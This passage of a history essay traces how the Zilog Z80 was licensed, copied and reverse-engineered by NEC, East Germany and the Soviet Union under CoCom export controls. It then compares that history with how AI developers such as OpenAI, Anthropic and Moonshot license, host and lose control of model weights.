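The companies settled in early 1984. NEC received a licence to go on making the Z80 and licences for other Zilog products, and Zilog received licences for some of NEC's designs. Both companies dropped their court cases, and the Trade Commission closed its investigation. Nobody ever ruled on whether NEC had broken the law by making the chip without a licence until then.

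Dataquest mentioned no payment in either direction. Within a month, Zilog had also licensed NEC to make the Z80000, its newest and most advanced processor, samples of which were not due to reach customers until 1985. Dataquest saw the licensing as part of a wider trend, since chips had become too expensive for every company to design its own, and Japan had loosened its restrictions on foreign investment in 1980.

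In return, Zilog gained the right to make NEC's V-series processors. The first two, the V20 and V30, could replace Intel's 8088 and 8086, and the 8088 was the processor in the IBM PC. Intel soon claimed that the V-series infringed its copyright. Zilog asked NEC to cover its losses if Intel won, and NEC refused. Tech Monitor reported that Zilog had by then made samples of both chips but never put them on sale.

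Zilog stopped making the chips and sued to have the 1984 agreement set aside, which would have revived its old claim against NEC. The outcome of that suit is unclear. NEC benefited immediately from its licence to make the Z80 because it was already producing millions of Z80s, but Zilog's benefit from the agreement depended on a court case to which it was not a party.

### A new law for chip layouts

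Zilog's action relied on patents, trademarks and copyright because US law had no specific protection for the layout of a chip. Congress added this protection later in 1984 with the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act. The Act gave the owner of a "mask work", meaning the pattern of a chip's layers, ten years of exclusive rights to reproduce it and to import or distribute chips that contain it. Unlike a patent applicant, the owner did not have to prove that the circuit was a new invention.

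The Act included an exception for reverse engineering. A competitor may reproduce a chip's layout to teach, analyse or evaluate it, and may use what it learns in another chip as long as that chip's layout is original. A company may therefore photograph a rival's chip and trace its circuits, but it may not turn the photographs directly into masks and sell the resulting chips.

The Act did not protect the original Z80, because it excluded chips that had gone on sale before July 1983. If it had applied, it would probably have treated the two best-documented copies differently. National might well have qualified for the exception because it had redrawn the chip for CMOS, while NEC's position would have depended on how closely its layout followed Zilog's. The traps caught both companies, so they applied more widely than the law did.

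### NEC v. Intel

The dispute that had spoiled Zilog's settlement concerned microcode, a small program inside a processor that breaks each instruction into simpler steps. The microcode of Intel's 8086 consists of 512 21-bit steps. Babbage (2023), in *Intel vs NEC*, traces the dispute to NEC's earlier copies of the 8086 and 8088, which Intel sued over in 1982. Intel and NEC had licensed each other's patents since 1976, but that agreement did not cover copyright in the microcode. In February 1983, NEC agreed to pay Intel a royalty on each chip.

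NEC then designed the V20 and V30, which ran the same programs faster and used new microcode with 29-bit steps. NEC believed it owed Intel nothing for these chips. Intel told potential customers that the chips infringed its copyright and that anyone using them might be sued. NEC asked a federal court in California to rule that the chips did not infringe.

An engineer who worked on NEC's new microcode had earlier extracted and studied Intel's, so NEC's lawyers commissioned a "clean-room" version as a fallback. One engineer studied Intel's processor and wrote a specification of what it did. Another, Gary Davidian, who had never seen Intel's microcode, wrote a new program from such specifications. He had six months and finished in 15 days. His version also resembled Intel's in places, which suggested that some of the similarities in NEC's microcode came from the task rather than from copying.

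The first judge, William Ingram, found in 1986 that copyright could protect Intel's microcode and that Intel had not lost this protection. He later withdrew because he owned $80 of Intel stock through an investment club. In the final ruling, in February 1989, his successor, Judge Gray, agreed that copyright could protect microcode but found that Intel had forfeited its own. Three of Intel's licensees, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi and NEC itself, had sold chips without the copyright notice that US law then required, and Intel had not made sure that they included one.

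Intel lost its copyright because its licensees left the copyright notice off chips they made, but it would have lost the case anyway. Judge Gray also found that NEC's microcode did not infringe, whether or not the copyright was valid, and that NEC's reverse engineering was not in itself an infringement. The forfeiture still showed a risk of second-sourcing that Zilog's founders do not seem to have discussed. A company that licenses its design relies on its licensees to protect its rights, and it could lose those rights if they omit the notice.

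Intel never claimed copyright in the 8086's instruction set, the list of instructions that programs use, so anyone who could design a processor independently was free to make one that worked the same way. Zilog had relied on the same freedom when it designed the Z80 to run programs written for Intel's 8080.

Intel benefited from its case even though it lost. The V20 and V30 spent more than four years under threat of an injunction, and Babbage thinks it very likely that this kept computer makers from using them. Zilog's decision not to sell its samples is direct evidence of this. By that comparison, the unresolved lawsuit held back a copy for several times as long as the traps in the Z80 had. The lawsuit was also more selective, because NEC could keep selling to anyone willing to take the risk.

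Intel had meanwhile changed its licensing policy and decided to have no second sources for the 80386, which it launched in 1985. People in the industry thought this was risky, but by 1989 it was proving very profitable. Intel could take the risk because so much software already depended on its processors, whereas Zilog in 1976 had been trying to persuade customers to write software for an unproven chip.

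### Hitachi improves the Z80

Hitachi's extended version of the Z80, the HD64180, put timers, serial connections and a memory controller on the same chip as the processor. It also added a multiply instruction and needed three clock cycles for a typical instruction instead of four.

The original Z80 could address 64 kilobytes of memory. Hitachi's chip could address up to a megabyte, but it still had to run old programs written for the smaller amount. It therefore gave a program a 64-kilobyte window that could move around the larger memory. This let customers upgrade and keep the software they had bought.

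In 1987 Zilog, as second source for the HD64180, announced its own version, the Z180. It also announced the Z280 that year, a more ambitious processor with a wider data path and a small amount of fast memory. By 1994, according to Feigel, Zilog was playing down the Z280 and encouraging engineers to go straight from the Z180 to its new Z380. The Z180 had become popular for use in fax machines and modems.

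Zilog itself was then shipping more than 30 million Z80-family chips a year, more than all the makers in Dataquest's table combined had shipped in 1983. A basic Z80 cost about a dollar.

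## 1980–1993: Copies made in East Germany, Romania and the Soviet Union under export controls

In 1980 a state-owned factory in Erfurt, East Germany, began producing an unlicensed copy of the Z80 called the U880, about four years after Zilog launched the original. NEC had brought out its copy within about eighteen months of buying samples. Romania and the Soviet Union made copies too. Unlike NEC, engineers in all three countries had to work under Western export controls, which restricted what companies could sell to communist states, including chipmaking machines.

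### How CoCom worked

Those governments coordinated their restrictions through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It grew out of talks between the United States, Britain and France after the Second World War, according to the US government study *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. A declassified CIA note dates CoCom's founding to January 1950 and lists its members as Japan and every NATO country except Iceland and Spain.

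CoCom had no treaty basis or standing in international law. Its members agreed on lists of restricted goods, which each government applied through its own export laws, so enforcement varied by country. Zatlin (2008), in *Out of Sight*, a history of East German industrial espionage, notes that West Germany never enforced the rules as thoroughly as the United States wanted. This weakened the embargo considerably, because East Germany obtained much of its restricted technology through West Germany.

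The lists covered dual-use technology (civilian goods that also had military uses) and blocked many microelectronic products. The rules on 8-bit machines loosened only in 1984. *Relaxed Rules for Computer Exports Spur Interest in Soviet-Bloc Markets* (Calonius and Karlin, 1984) reported that, after several years of negotiation, CoCom had agreed to allow exports of most 8-bit computers and some 16-bit ones but would still bar 32-bit machines.

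The American version of the new rules took effect on 1 January 1985. The San Francisco Chronicle's *New Export Rules for Computers* (1985) lists the Apple II and the Kaypro, which ran on a Z80, among the machines companies could now export. The Apple Macintosh and IBM's PC XT remained under control. CoCom wanted to allow exports of simple civilian computers and block any with a potential military use, but Dow Jones (1985) noted that the two were not always easy to tell apart. In August 1989, according to COMPUTE!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989), CoCom also lifted controls on computers of the IBM AT class, most of which used Intel's 80286 or an equivalent.

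These decisions concerned complete computers. The press reports do not mention processors sold separately, and at the start of 1985 the United States had still not issued its new rules on chipmaking equipment. The Soviet bloc could therefore buy a finished 8-bit computer, while the tools for making its parts apparently remained under export controls. By then, Erfurt had been producing the U880 for at least four years.

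### Erfurt copies the Z80

East Germany had been slow to invest in chips. In March 1961, as the American company Fairchild was bringing the first integrated circuits to market, the physicist Werner Hartmann received an offer to lead East German research on them. The country already had physicists who understood the underlying science, according to *Werner Hartmann und der Aufbau der Mikroelektronikindustrie in der DDR* (Augustine, 2003). But in 1977 the ruling party's Central Committee learned that the country was "up to nine years" behind the world leaders in microelectronics, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2021).

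That June the party declared microelectronics a key technology, and by 1989 it had spent billions of marks on the field. The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, obtained restricted hardware, software and know-how in the West, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of its files. Production of the U880 started about three years after the party's decision, so at least part of the four-year gap between the Z80 and its East German copy passed before East Germany had made chips a priority.

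The U880 ran the Z80's whole instruction set, including instructions that Zilog had never documented. It also reproduced errors in Zilog's design, with a few tiny exceptions. Erfurt copied the Z80's supporting chips as well, so a designer could build most of a computer from East German parts. The U880's pins were 2.5 millimetres apart instead of the Western 2.54, a difference of about three quarters of a millimetre along a row of twenty pins. Erfurt made separate export versions with Western spacing.

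The U880 became by far the most common microprocessor in East Germany, where it ran office computers, home computers and an arcade game. Erfurt also built chess computers around it, and the first of these used programs copied from an American machine, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *VEB Mikroelektronik Erfurt*. One office computer, the PC 1715, had a second U880 just to run its keyboard, which suggests the chip was not especially scarce by then. Computer makers in Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and the Soviet Union also used the U880.

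It is unclear how Erfurt got the design. Its engineers could have worked from ordinary Z80s, which Zilog and its second sources sold openly, and a few samples would have fitted in a pocket. The CIA's *Science and Technology in the German Democratic Republic* (1985) said that small items were so easy to move across the border from West Germany that it was surprising not to see more of this traffic. No account explains how the engineers dealt with Zilog's traps, or whether they had help from someone with access to the masks.

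The CIA assessment is a poor guide to the U880. It listed Intel's 8080 and Zilog's later Z8000 among the processors East Germany had obtained, but did not mention the Z80, which Erfurt had been copying for about five years. The assessment warned, however, that American intelligence had very limited means of assessing East German technology.

Romania also made an unlicensed copy, the MMN80CPU. Its date is uncertain, and its makers may have worked from a Zilog chip or from the U880, which several Romanian home computers used.

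### Buying around the embargo

Much more is known about how East Germany acquired restricted goods in the 1980s. Zatlin follows the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, a senior foreign-trade official who bought electronics for the Stasi. In March 1985 a West German businessman sold him 3,000 semiconductors and a computer monitor for 60,000 West German marks (DM). Ronneberger's car broke down as he drove the goods back to East Berlin, and a stranger in a BMW with diplomatic plates towed him.

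Importers often simply falsified paperwork. Ronneberger brought in a machine for computer-aided design and manufacturing by misdescribing it in the middle of a very long shipping list. He also falsified a bill of sale to import polished silicon wafers. In 1984 a camper van carrying 15,855 pieces of silicon, worth DM 660,000, caught fire in Erfurt, and about DM 250,000 worth burned. Zatlin describes the cargo as silicon chips, but the term in the Stasi report he cites is *Si-Scheiben*, which means silicon wafers.

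If they were wafers, the embargo affected even the raw material for chips. Ronneberger paid 30 to 80 per cent above the normal price for embargoed goods. A mark-up on wafers raises the cost of every chip, because a fab uses up wafers every day, whereas a copier needs to obtain a design only once.

East Germany even managed to import two entire chip factories. But according to *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*, a review of three histories of the industry, its suppliers could not provide long-term service contracts, and secrecy made it hard for engineers on the two sides to share information. Some suppliers abandoned projects halfway through under pressure from their governments. As a result, East German engineers had to solve many production problems without their suppliers' help.

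Spying still looked like a bargain to those who paid for it. The CIA cited a defector's account in which the Stasi spent 3 million East German marks on illegally acquired technology that later saved industry an estimated 300 million. It thought the estimate was credible because companies had to pay the Stasi 10 per cent of such savings, and so had no reason to exaggerate them. However, the estimate presumably counts the development work that East Germany avoided, which is only the one-off cost of the design. That saving can be real even if each chip then costs far too much to make.

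### What it cost to make the chips

An undated CIA report, *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe*, described East German equipment as "not very good". Some furnaces worked so badly that operators had shut them down. Misaligned masks were a main cause of low yields. Each mask has to line up with the patterns left by earlier ones, and a small error can misplace a connection and ruin the chip. The report probably predates the U880, since it describes a country still struggling to start making integrated circuits. By 1985 the CIA rated East German production capability as "very good".

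Historians' cost figures are for memory chips, not the U880. Conversions from West German marks in the table below use the official 1986 rate of 3.6 East German marks per West German mark.

| Chip | East German figure | Foreign price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-kilobit memory, 1985 (Zatlin) | 5.50–6.50 marks, selling price | 2.70–3.20 marks, South Korean offer | About 2 |
| 256-kilobit memory (Zatlin) | More than 566 marks, production cost | 18–54 marks | 10–31 |
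| 256-kilobit memory (*Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*) | 538 marks, production cost | About 14 marks | About 37 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 64-kilobit figure is a selling price that may have included a subsidy. The government sold the 256-kilobit chip to East German manufacturers for 17 marks, about 3 per cent of its production cost. The official exchange rate also overstated the value of the East German mark. The gap with world prices is narrower at the black-market rate of more than five to one, but East German production still cost several times the world price.

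The 64-kilobit figures come from a deal that Ronneberger negotiated in July 1985 to buy about 50,000 chips from South Korea. The supplier agreed to print an East German manufacturer's name on them. During the talks, one of Ronneberger's colleagues blurted out that the main purpose was to "save face before the Politburo", the party's top leadership. Some of the chips that East Germany appeared to have made may therefore have been imported.

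The 256-kilobit chip is a good example of how little it could help to get a design cheaply. In 1985 Japan's Toshiba agreed to supply East Germany with the equipment and know-how for DM 25 million. Two years later the CIA revealed that Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Afraid of a second scandal, Toshiba offered to return 95 per cent of East Germany's money if it destroyed the designs. Ronneberger had copies made, destroyed those in front of Toshiba's representatives and kept the originals.

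If Toshiba paid the refund in full, East Germany got the technology for DM 1.25 million. It made about 500,000 chips, so the technology cost DM 2.50 per chip, or 9 East German marks at the official rate, less than 2 per cent of what each chip cost to make. Western and Japanese manufacturers normally needed a run of around 120 million to make such a chip worthwhile, and East Germany had no market near that size.

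These multiples probably overstate the extra cost of the U880, which was a simpler chip with much larger features. Erfurt also made it for more than a decade, long enough for engineers to improve the yield. Erfurt sold slower, out-of-specification versions to hobbyists, but those sales do not show how many chips failed.

### The Soviet T34VM1

Soviet demand for the Z80 grew in the late 1980s with copies of the Sinclair ZX Spectrum, a cheap British home computer with a huge library of games. Soviet manufacturers could replace the Spectrum's custom chip with a set of ordinary logic chips, but they had to buy the processor abroad. According to *The Story of the Soviet Z80 Processor* (Yakovlev, 2021), the research institute NIITT and the Angstrem factory, both in Zelenograd near Moscow, organised a project in 1990 to make their own version.

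The chief designer, Yuri Otrokhov, had served in a tank crew and named the chip T34VM1 after the T-34, the tank in which he had learned to drive. Its official designation was KR1858VM1 in a plastic package and KM1858VM1 in a ceramic one. Otrokhov's department had designed original processors but had never copied one, so it brought in specialists who could work out a circuit from its layout. Boris Malashevich, who worked at NIITT, wrote that after four iterations in nine months the team had a complete equivalent of the Z80A, a faster version of the Z80.

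The team ran into Zilog's traps. In one place the layout showed a NAND gate with three inputs, but the circuit behaved as if it had two. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 1. On this type of chip, that is because its input transistors are connected in series between the output and ground, and all of them must conduct to pull the output down to 0. Zilog had made one of the three transistors conduct permanently, so only the other two inputs affected the result. When that transistor's input was 0 and the other two were 1, the gate drawn in the layout would output 1, but the one in the Z80 output 0.

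At first the engineers could find such traps only after a circuit failed, by touching fine electrical probes to points inside the chip. Once they understood how the traps worked, they developed a way to detect them. Four iterations in nine months is a little over two months each, about twice as long as the one month that Faggin's account implies for a production run. Probing may have let the team find several traps in a single iteration, which would explain why it needed only four. The nine months also covered the rest of the copying work, so we can't tell from them how much time the team spent on the traps alone.

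However, for the first chips sold as the T34VM1, Angstrem put Erfurt's dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) into Soviet packages rather than using this team's work. Photographs of an early T34VM1 show a die marked "U880/5". A later chip, pictured in Zeptobars' *KR1858VM1* (2013), also has an Erfurt die, marked "U880/6". This newer die measured about 3.6 by 3.4 millimetres, roughly half the area of Zilog's original layout, and could run at up to 8 megahertz.

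Yakovlev thinks Erfurt most likely sent dies and masks to the Soviet Union before German reunification in October 1990. Bare U880 dies continued to reach Russian and Ukrainian companies until about 1993. Angstrem began using its own masks in late 1993, when the U880 marking disappeared and a small heart appeared in the middle of the die. A chip from another former Soviet factory, dated early 1993, already had the heart, so the new masks may be some months older.

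Either way, Soviet engineers took about three years from the start of the project to begin production with their own masks. Malashevich's nine months can be, at most, the time they took to reach a working design. By the time Angstrem no longer needed dies from Erfurt, the Z80 had been on sale for sixteen or seventeen years.

### A quirk that two copies share

Yakovlev gives two accounts of how independently Angstrem designed its own version. In one, the engineers worked out the circuit and gave it a different layout. In the other, they copied the East German layout exactly, except where Angstrem's manufacturing process required a change. The chips' behaviour supports the second account, or at least suggests that Angstrem drew heavily on the U880.

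The evidence is how the chips handle OUTI, an instruction that sends a byte from memory to an external device. The Z80 has a bit called the carry flag, which normally records whether an addition has exceeded 255, the largest number eight bits can hold. After OUTI, a Zilog chip adds the byte it just sent to the contents of a register (a small store inside the processor) called L, and sets the carry flag if the total exceeds 255, whereas the U880 doesn't set the flag this way.

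Suppose a program clears the carry flag and runs OUTI with a byte of 100, and L then holds 200. The total is 300, so a Zilog chip sets the flag to 1, while the U880, the T34VM1 and the T34VM1's Soviet successors leave it at 0. The T34VM1 and its successors also match the U880 in the behaviour of a hidden internal register that programs can observe only through two undocumented flags.

If a copy has the same faults as the original, it probably descends from the original. The carry flag allows a more precise conclusion, because the Soviet chips differ from Zilog's in the same way that the East German chip does. An engineer working only from a Zilog chip would have had no reason to introduce that difference. (A similar inference arises when an AI model reproduces the peculiarities of a rival's model.)

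This adds nothing new about the early Soviet chips, since their dies were U880s, but it is informative about the later ones, which Angstrem made with its own masks and without the U880 marking. Two teams could have made the same mistake independently, perhaps because the same trap misled both. They are much less likely to have arrived independently at two separate quirks, especially as Angstrem had been handling Erfurt's dies for years.

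### Did the controls work?

Otto-von-Guericke Universität's *U880* (2022), which describes a chip in the university's computer collection, treats the chip as evidence of both the Western embargo and the leaks in the Iron Curtain. If the controls were meant to keep the Z80's design out of the Soviet bloc, they failed. They could hardly have succeeded while the Z80 was on open sale in the West.

A better case for the controls is that they made copying slower and more expensive. Erfurt took two to three years longer than NEC to copy the Z80, which is probably the longest delay the embargo could have caused. Its effect was likely smaller, since East Germany did not make microelectronics a priority until 1977 and NEC was already a much stronger chip maker.

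Later generations took longer. East Germany began mass-producing 16-bit processors seven and a half years after they appeared in the United States, according to Zatlin, and it could not make a 32-bit processor until 1989. Zatlin traces the 32-bit design to information stolen from Intel, while the Chessprogramming wiki identifies a chip presented to the country's leader in August 1989 as a reverse-engineered MicroVAX 78032. East Germany presented a 1-megabit memory chip in 1988, when Western companies were already developing 4-megabit ones.

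The evidence is mixed on whether East Germany fell further behind with each generation of chips. The lag was four years for the Z80 and seven and a half for 16-bit processors, but the first figure runs to the start of production and the second to mass production. Estimates for the industry as a whole suggest a fairly constant gap, of up to nine years in 1977 and seven or eight years behind the United States by about 1990. East German semiconductor production rose by almost 800 per cent in eight years, but other countries grew faster, and East Germany's share of the world microelectronics market halved during the 1980s to 0.4 per cent.

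West Germany, a CoCom member that could buy American technology freely, started making 16-bit processors about three years after the United States. East Germany started four and a half years after West Germany. That gap reflects the embargo and all the other differences between the two countries, including East Germany's central planning and small home market.

*Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR* puts much of the blame on economic isolation. East Germany tried to produce between 50 and 83 per cent of the electronic components it needed, depending on the estimate, while West Germany produced 20 to 30 per cent. East German production runs were therefore short and costs high. CoCom contributed to this isolation, as did a shortage of foreign currency and the secrecy of the Soviet military industry, which shared little even with its closest ally.

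The embargo also protected East German manufacturers from Western competitors. They sometimes made profits of 50 per cent on computers sold within the Soviet bloc, where customers could not easily buy Western machines. Just as East Germany was about to produce a 16-bit chip in volume, CoCom took that type of chip off its list and let those customers buy it from the West. Once a copier has paid for a factory, the originator can therefore do more damage to it by selling the product than by withholding it.

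The Soviet delay is even harder to attribute to CoCom. By the time Angstrem's project began, most 8-bit computers had been free of the embargo for five years, and Soviet computer makers were already buying Z80s abroad. Yet sales of complete computers had been small. In 1984 Sinclair had sold only 400 of its Z80-based ZX81 computers to Czechoslovakia, and a French computer executive told Calonius and Karlin that the Eastern bloc had little money. By 1990, a lack of foreign currency probably encouraged a Soviet copy more than any ban on sales did.

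### Erfurt after reunification

When Germany reunified on 3 October 1990, Western courts gained jurisdiction over the Erfurt works. Zilog could probably have sued the works or its successors over the U880, but it did not. The works became a private company and split in 1992 into two firms, Thesys and X-Fab. Thesys operated until 1999, according to CPU Shack's *East German CPU's*, and sold an 8-megahertz version of the chip as the Z80H.

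Zilog's reasons for not suing are unknown, but by then it had little to gain from a lawsuit. A basic Z80 would soon cost about a dollar, while the Erfurt firms had a working fab, experienced engineers and customers who already used the processor. Zilog made Thesys a distributor and X-Fab a manufacturer, and X-Fab kept making the U880 under Zilog's brand.

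## 2020–2026: How AI developers license models, and what the terms control

Zilog's Z80 licences let other companies make the chip in their own fabs. The closest equivalent in AI is an agreement that lets a cloud company run a developer's model in its own data centres and sell access to it. Microsoft has had such rights to OpenAI's models since 2020.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in September 2020 it announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. OpenAI continued to sell hosted access to GPT-3, but Microsoft was the only other company that could build the model itself into its products.

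Microsoft combined roles that Zilog had kept separate. It financed OpenAI, as Exxon had financed Zilog, and it owned the computers OpenAI depended on. It could also sell the product for its own profit, a right that Zilog had at first refused Synertek. OpenAI accepted the risk of competing with its own supplier, presumably because it could not get enough money and computing power elsewhere on better terms.

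In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. The licence thus gave customers the same assurance that Z80 buyers had wanted from a second source.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025. As Lockwood summarises it, Microsoft's rights to "research IP", meaning OpenAI's confidential development methods, would last until 2030 or until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Lockwood found the boundary between research IP and other intellectual property unclear, but the companies explicitly excluded model weights and the code for running them from research IP. Microsoft's rights to models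 and products ran until 2032, so it could use finished models for longer than it could learn how OpenAI made them. A chip licensee with the masks but no help from the designers would be in a similar position.

In April 2026 the licence became non-exclusive. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve all its products through any cloud provider, although new products would normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the amendment partly reflected existing arrangements.

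Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a cap. Designers do not usually pay their licensees, but Microsoft also invests in OpenAI and rents it computing capacity. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total.

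If OpenAI failed before 2032, Microsoft would have the weights and, under the published terms, permission to use them. The companies have not published the full contract, so it is unclear whether Microsoft could still run a model in 2033 that it received in 2031.

### Claude on other companies' machines

Anthropic sells access to its model Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's service, Bedrock, offers Claude alongside models from many other developers. According to Amazon's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the company deploys each developer's models in a dedicated account inside its own network, and the developer cannot access that account. Amazon's computers therefore hold a working copy of Claude's weights that Anthropic cannot reach.

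This arrangement protects customers' data but prevents some of the monitoring a developer can do when it hosts a model itself. Amazon has since made exceptions for certain models, requiring customers to accept a setting that lets AWS keep their data and share it with the developer.

If Anthropic collapsed, Amazon could physically keep running Claude, but it might not be allowed to. AWS documentation quoted on AWS re:Post, the company's support forum, calls the place where a developer uploads its models an "escrow account". In an ordinary software escrow, a third party keeps a supplier's source code and releases it to customers if the supplier fails. The AWS passage describes only which accounts can access the files, not what happens to them if the developer fails. Without a contractual right to continue, Amazon would have to negotiate with whoever acquired Anthropic's assets.

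A customer is more likely to lose access to a model because its developer withdraws it than because the developer collapses. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf makes coding software, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Windsurf said that it had less than five days' notice. It still had some access to Claude through other hosts, though not enough for all its users. Having a second supplier of the same model helped only because Anthropic had not told the hosts to cut Windsurf off as well. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases for as long as the company exists, but that promise does not oblige it to keep selling access to them.

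### A second supplier or a rival model?

Zilog's customers wanted a second maker because their software would run only on a Z80. A company that builds on an AI model can usually switch to another model more easily. Many model servers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, includes instructions for running such a server with its Kimi K3. Zilog had used the same tactic when it made the Z80 run programs written for Intel's 8080. Models are less compatible than those chips were, because two models can answer the same request differently, so a careful customer has to test its product again after switching.

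The invented customer from the Z80's early days stood to earn $1 million from a product whose only supplier had an even chance of failing, so its expected loss was $500,000. If that customer relied on an AI model instead and could switch to an equally good rival for $50,000, its expected loss would be $25,000, and it should pay no more than that for a second supplier of the original model.

Large buyers act as if being able to switch models protects them better than having a second copy of one. Microsoft has the strongest rights to OpenAI's models of any outside company, yet it has added Claude to parts of its Copilot assistant (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*) and is building its own frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). The Z80 stayed in demand for decades, but in AI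 a competitor can bring out a better model within months, and a second copy of the old one would not help the buyer.

Buyers still want the same model from several hosts, mostly for practical reasons. They may already have a contract with one cloud, need their data to stay in a particular country, or find that the developer has run out of capacity. This lack of capacity puts some developers close to Zilog's position in 1976, when it had a successful product but no factory.

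### What open-weight licences require

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and had to pause new sign-ups because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. It released the weights on 27 July, so for eleven days it was the only company offering the model. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and an Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes twelve H200s just to hold the model. Anyone may download K3, but most people who want to use it will need another company to host it.

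Moonshot wrote its licence to account for this fact. The table compares the licence's conditions with those Meta set for its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

| | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs separate permission | Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out | Companies that host models for others, if their group's total revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months |
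| Showing the name | "Built with Llama" on products that contain the model | "Kimi K3" on products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Limits on use | A list of banned uses | Applicable law |
| Limits on place | No rights for people or companies based in the European Union | None |
| Training other models on its answers | Allowed, but a model released this way must have a name starting with "Llama" | No specific condition |
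| Ending the licence | Meta can end it after a breach, and the user must then delete the model | No provision |

Meta's threshold affected only a handful of its largest competitors, but Moonshot's covers nearly every hosting company because it counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million figure "comically low" and concludes that practically every host will have to sign a contract. Companies that use K3 only internally, or through a host that Moonshot has certified, are exempt from the contract and the display rule.

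This condition was new. Moonshot AI had released the earlier Kimi K2 under a standard permissive licence, adding only the rule about displaying the name. Other Chinese developers have tightened their terms too. BestHub reports that the licence for MiniMax's M2.7 bars all commercial use without written permission, including use of modified versions.

By August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported that Amazon added K3 to Bedrock in September under a revenue-sharing deal, and that Alibaba's cloud business agreed to a similar one. At Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30 per cent share would be $4.50. This payment adds to the cost of running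 a copy, whereas a royalty on a chip adds to the cost of making one. Charging per copy makes little sense when a host can duplicate the model file at will.

The revenue share also limits how far hosts can undercut the developer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted seven providers selling K3 on release day, most of them at exactly Moonshot's prices. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* calls this surprising, since the hosts run the model on their own machines and have different costs, but reports no known evidence that Moonshot fixed the price. Hosts that all charge the same do little to convince customers that prices will stay low, as a second source is supposed to do. Customers have more reason to be reassured by their right to run K3 themselves.

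Hosts can also damage a model's reputation by setting it up wrongly. Moonshot traced a significant fraction of its support requests to hosts that had done this with an earlier Kimi model, and released a tool to check hosts' installations (AI Beat, 2026). DigitalOcean, which hosts K3, tested its installation against Moonshot's own results before putting it on sale.

The contracts expose Moonshot to a new risk, because the US government can prohibit a contract with a Chinese company more easily than it can ban the use of weights that anyone can download. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that American courts would allow such a ban, because a download may count as a transfer of information. The US Commerce Department can already block certain technology transactions with companies from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, and sanctions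 would have the same effect.

Moonshot took the same approach with its next flagship, K3.1 Pro. It launched the model in October 2026 and put the weights on the download site Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

K3 downloads in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy is identical to the original and runs without contacting Moonshot. Whoever has the copy can duplicate it, rename it or move it to an offline computer. Meta's licence requires a user to delete Llama after a serious breach, but Meta has to know who the user is and take the user's word that no copies remain.

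A modified copy of a model can be hard to spot, even in a popular product. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Outsiders noticed a model name in the software that revealed its origin. Willison records Moonshot's statement that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised partnership through Fireworks, a hosting company, so the copy was licensed. If it had been unlicensed, Moonshot might have needed similar luck to find out.

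A chip licensor had more ways to enforce its terms than an AI developer has. A manufacturer that kept its masks after losing its licence still needed a fab to use them, and customers could open the chips it sold and customs officers could seize them.

An early leak shows how quickly people can spread weights in breach of the terms attached to them. Meta announced its first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, offering the weights to researchers who applied, under a licence that barred commercial use. On 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the source, but it was probably someone Meta had approved. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process and asked websites to take down copies and links. By then hobbyists were already adapting the models to run on laptops. That July, Meta released Llama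 2 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially.

The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it suspected that it came from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. It was a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had trained from Llama 2 and marked so that it could recognise the copy. Mensch did not demand its removal, but suggested on the download page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

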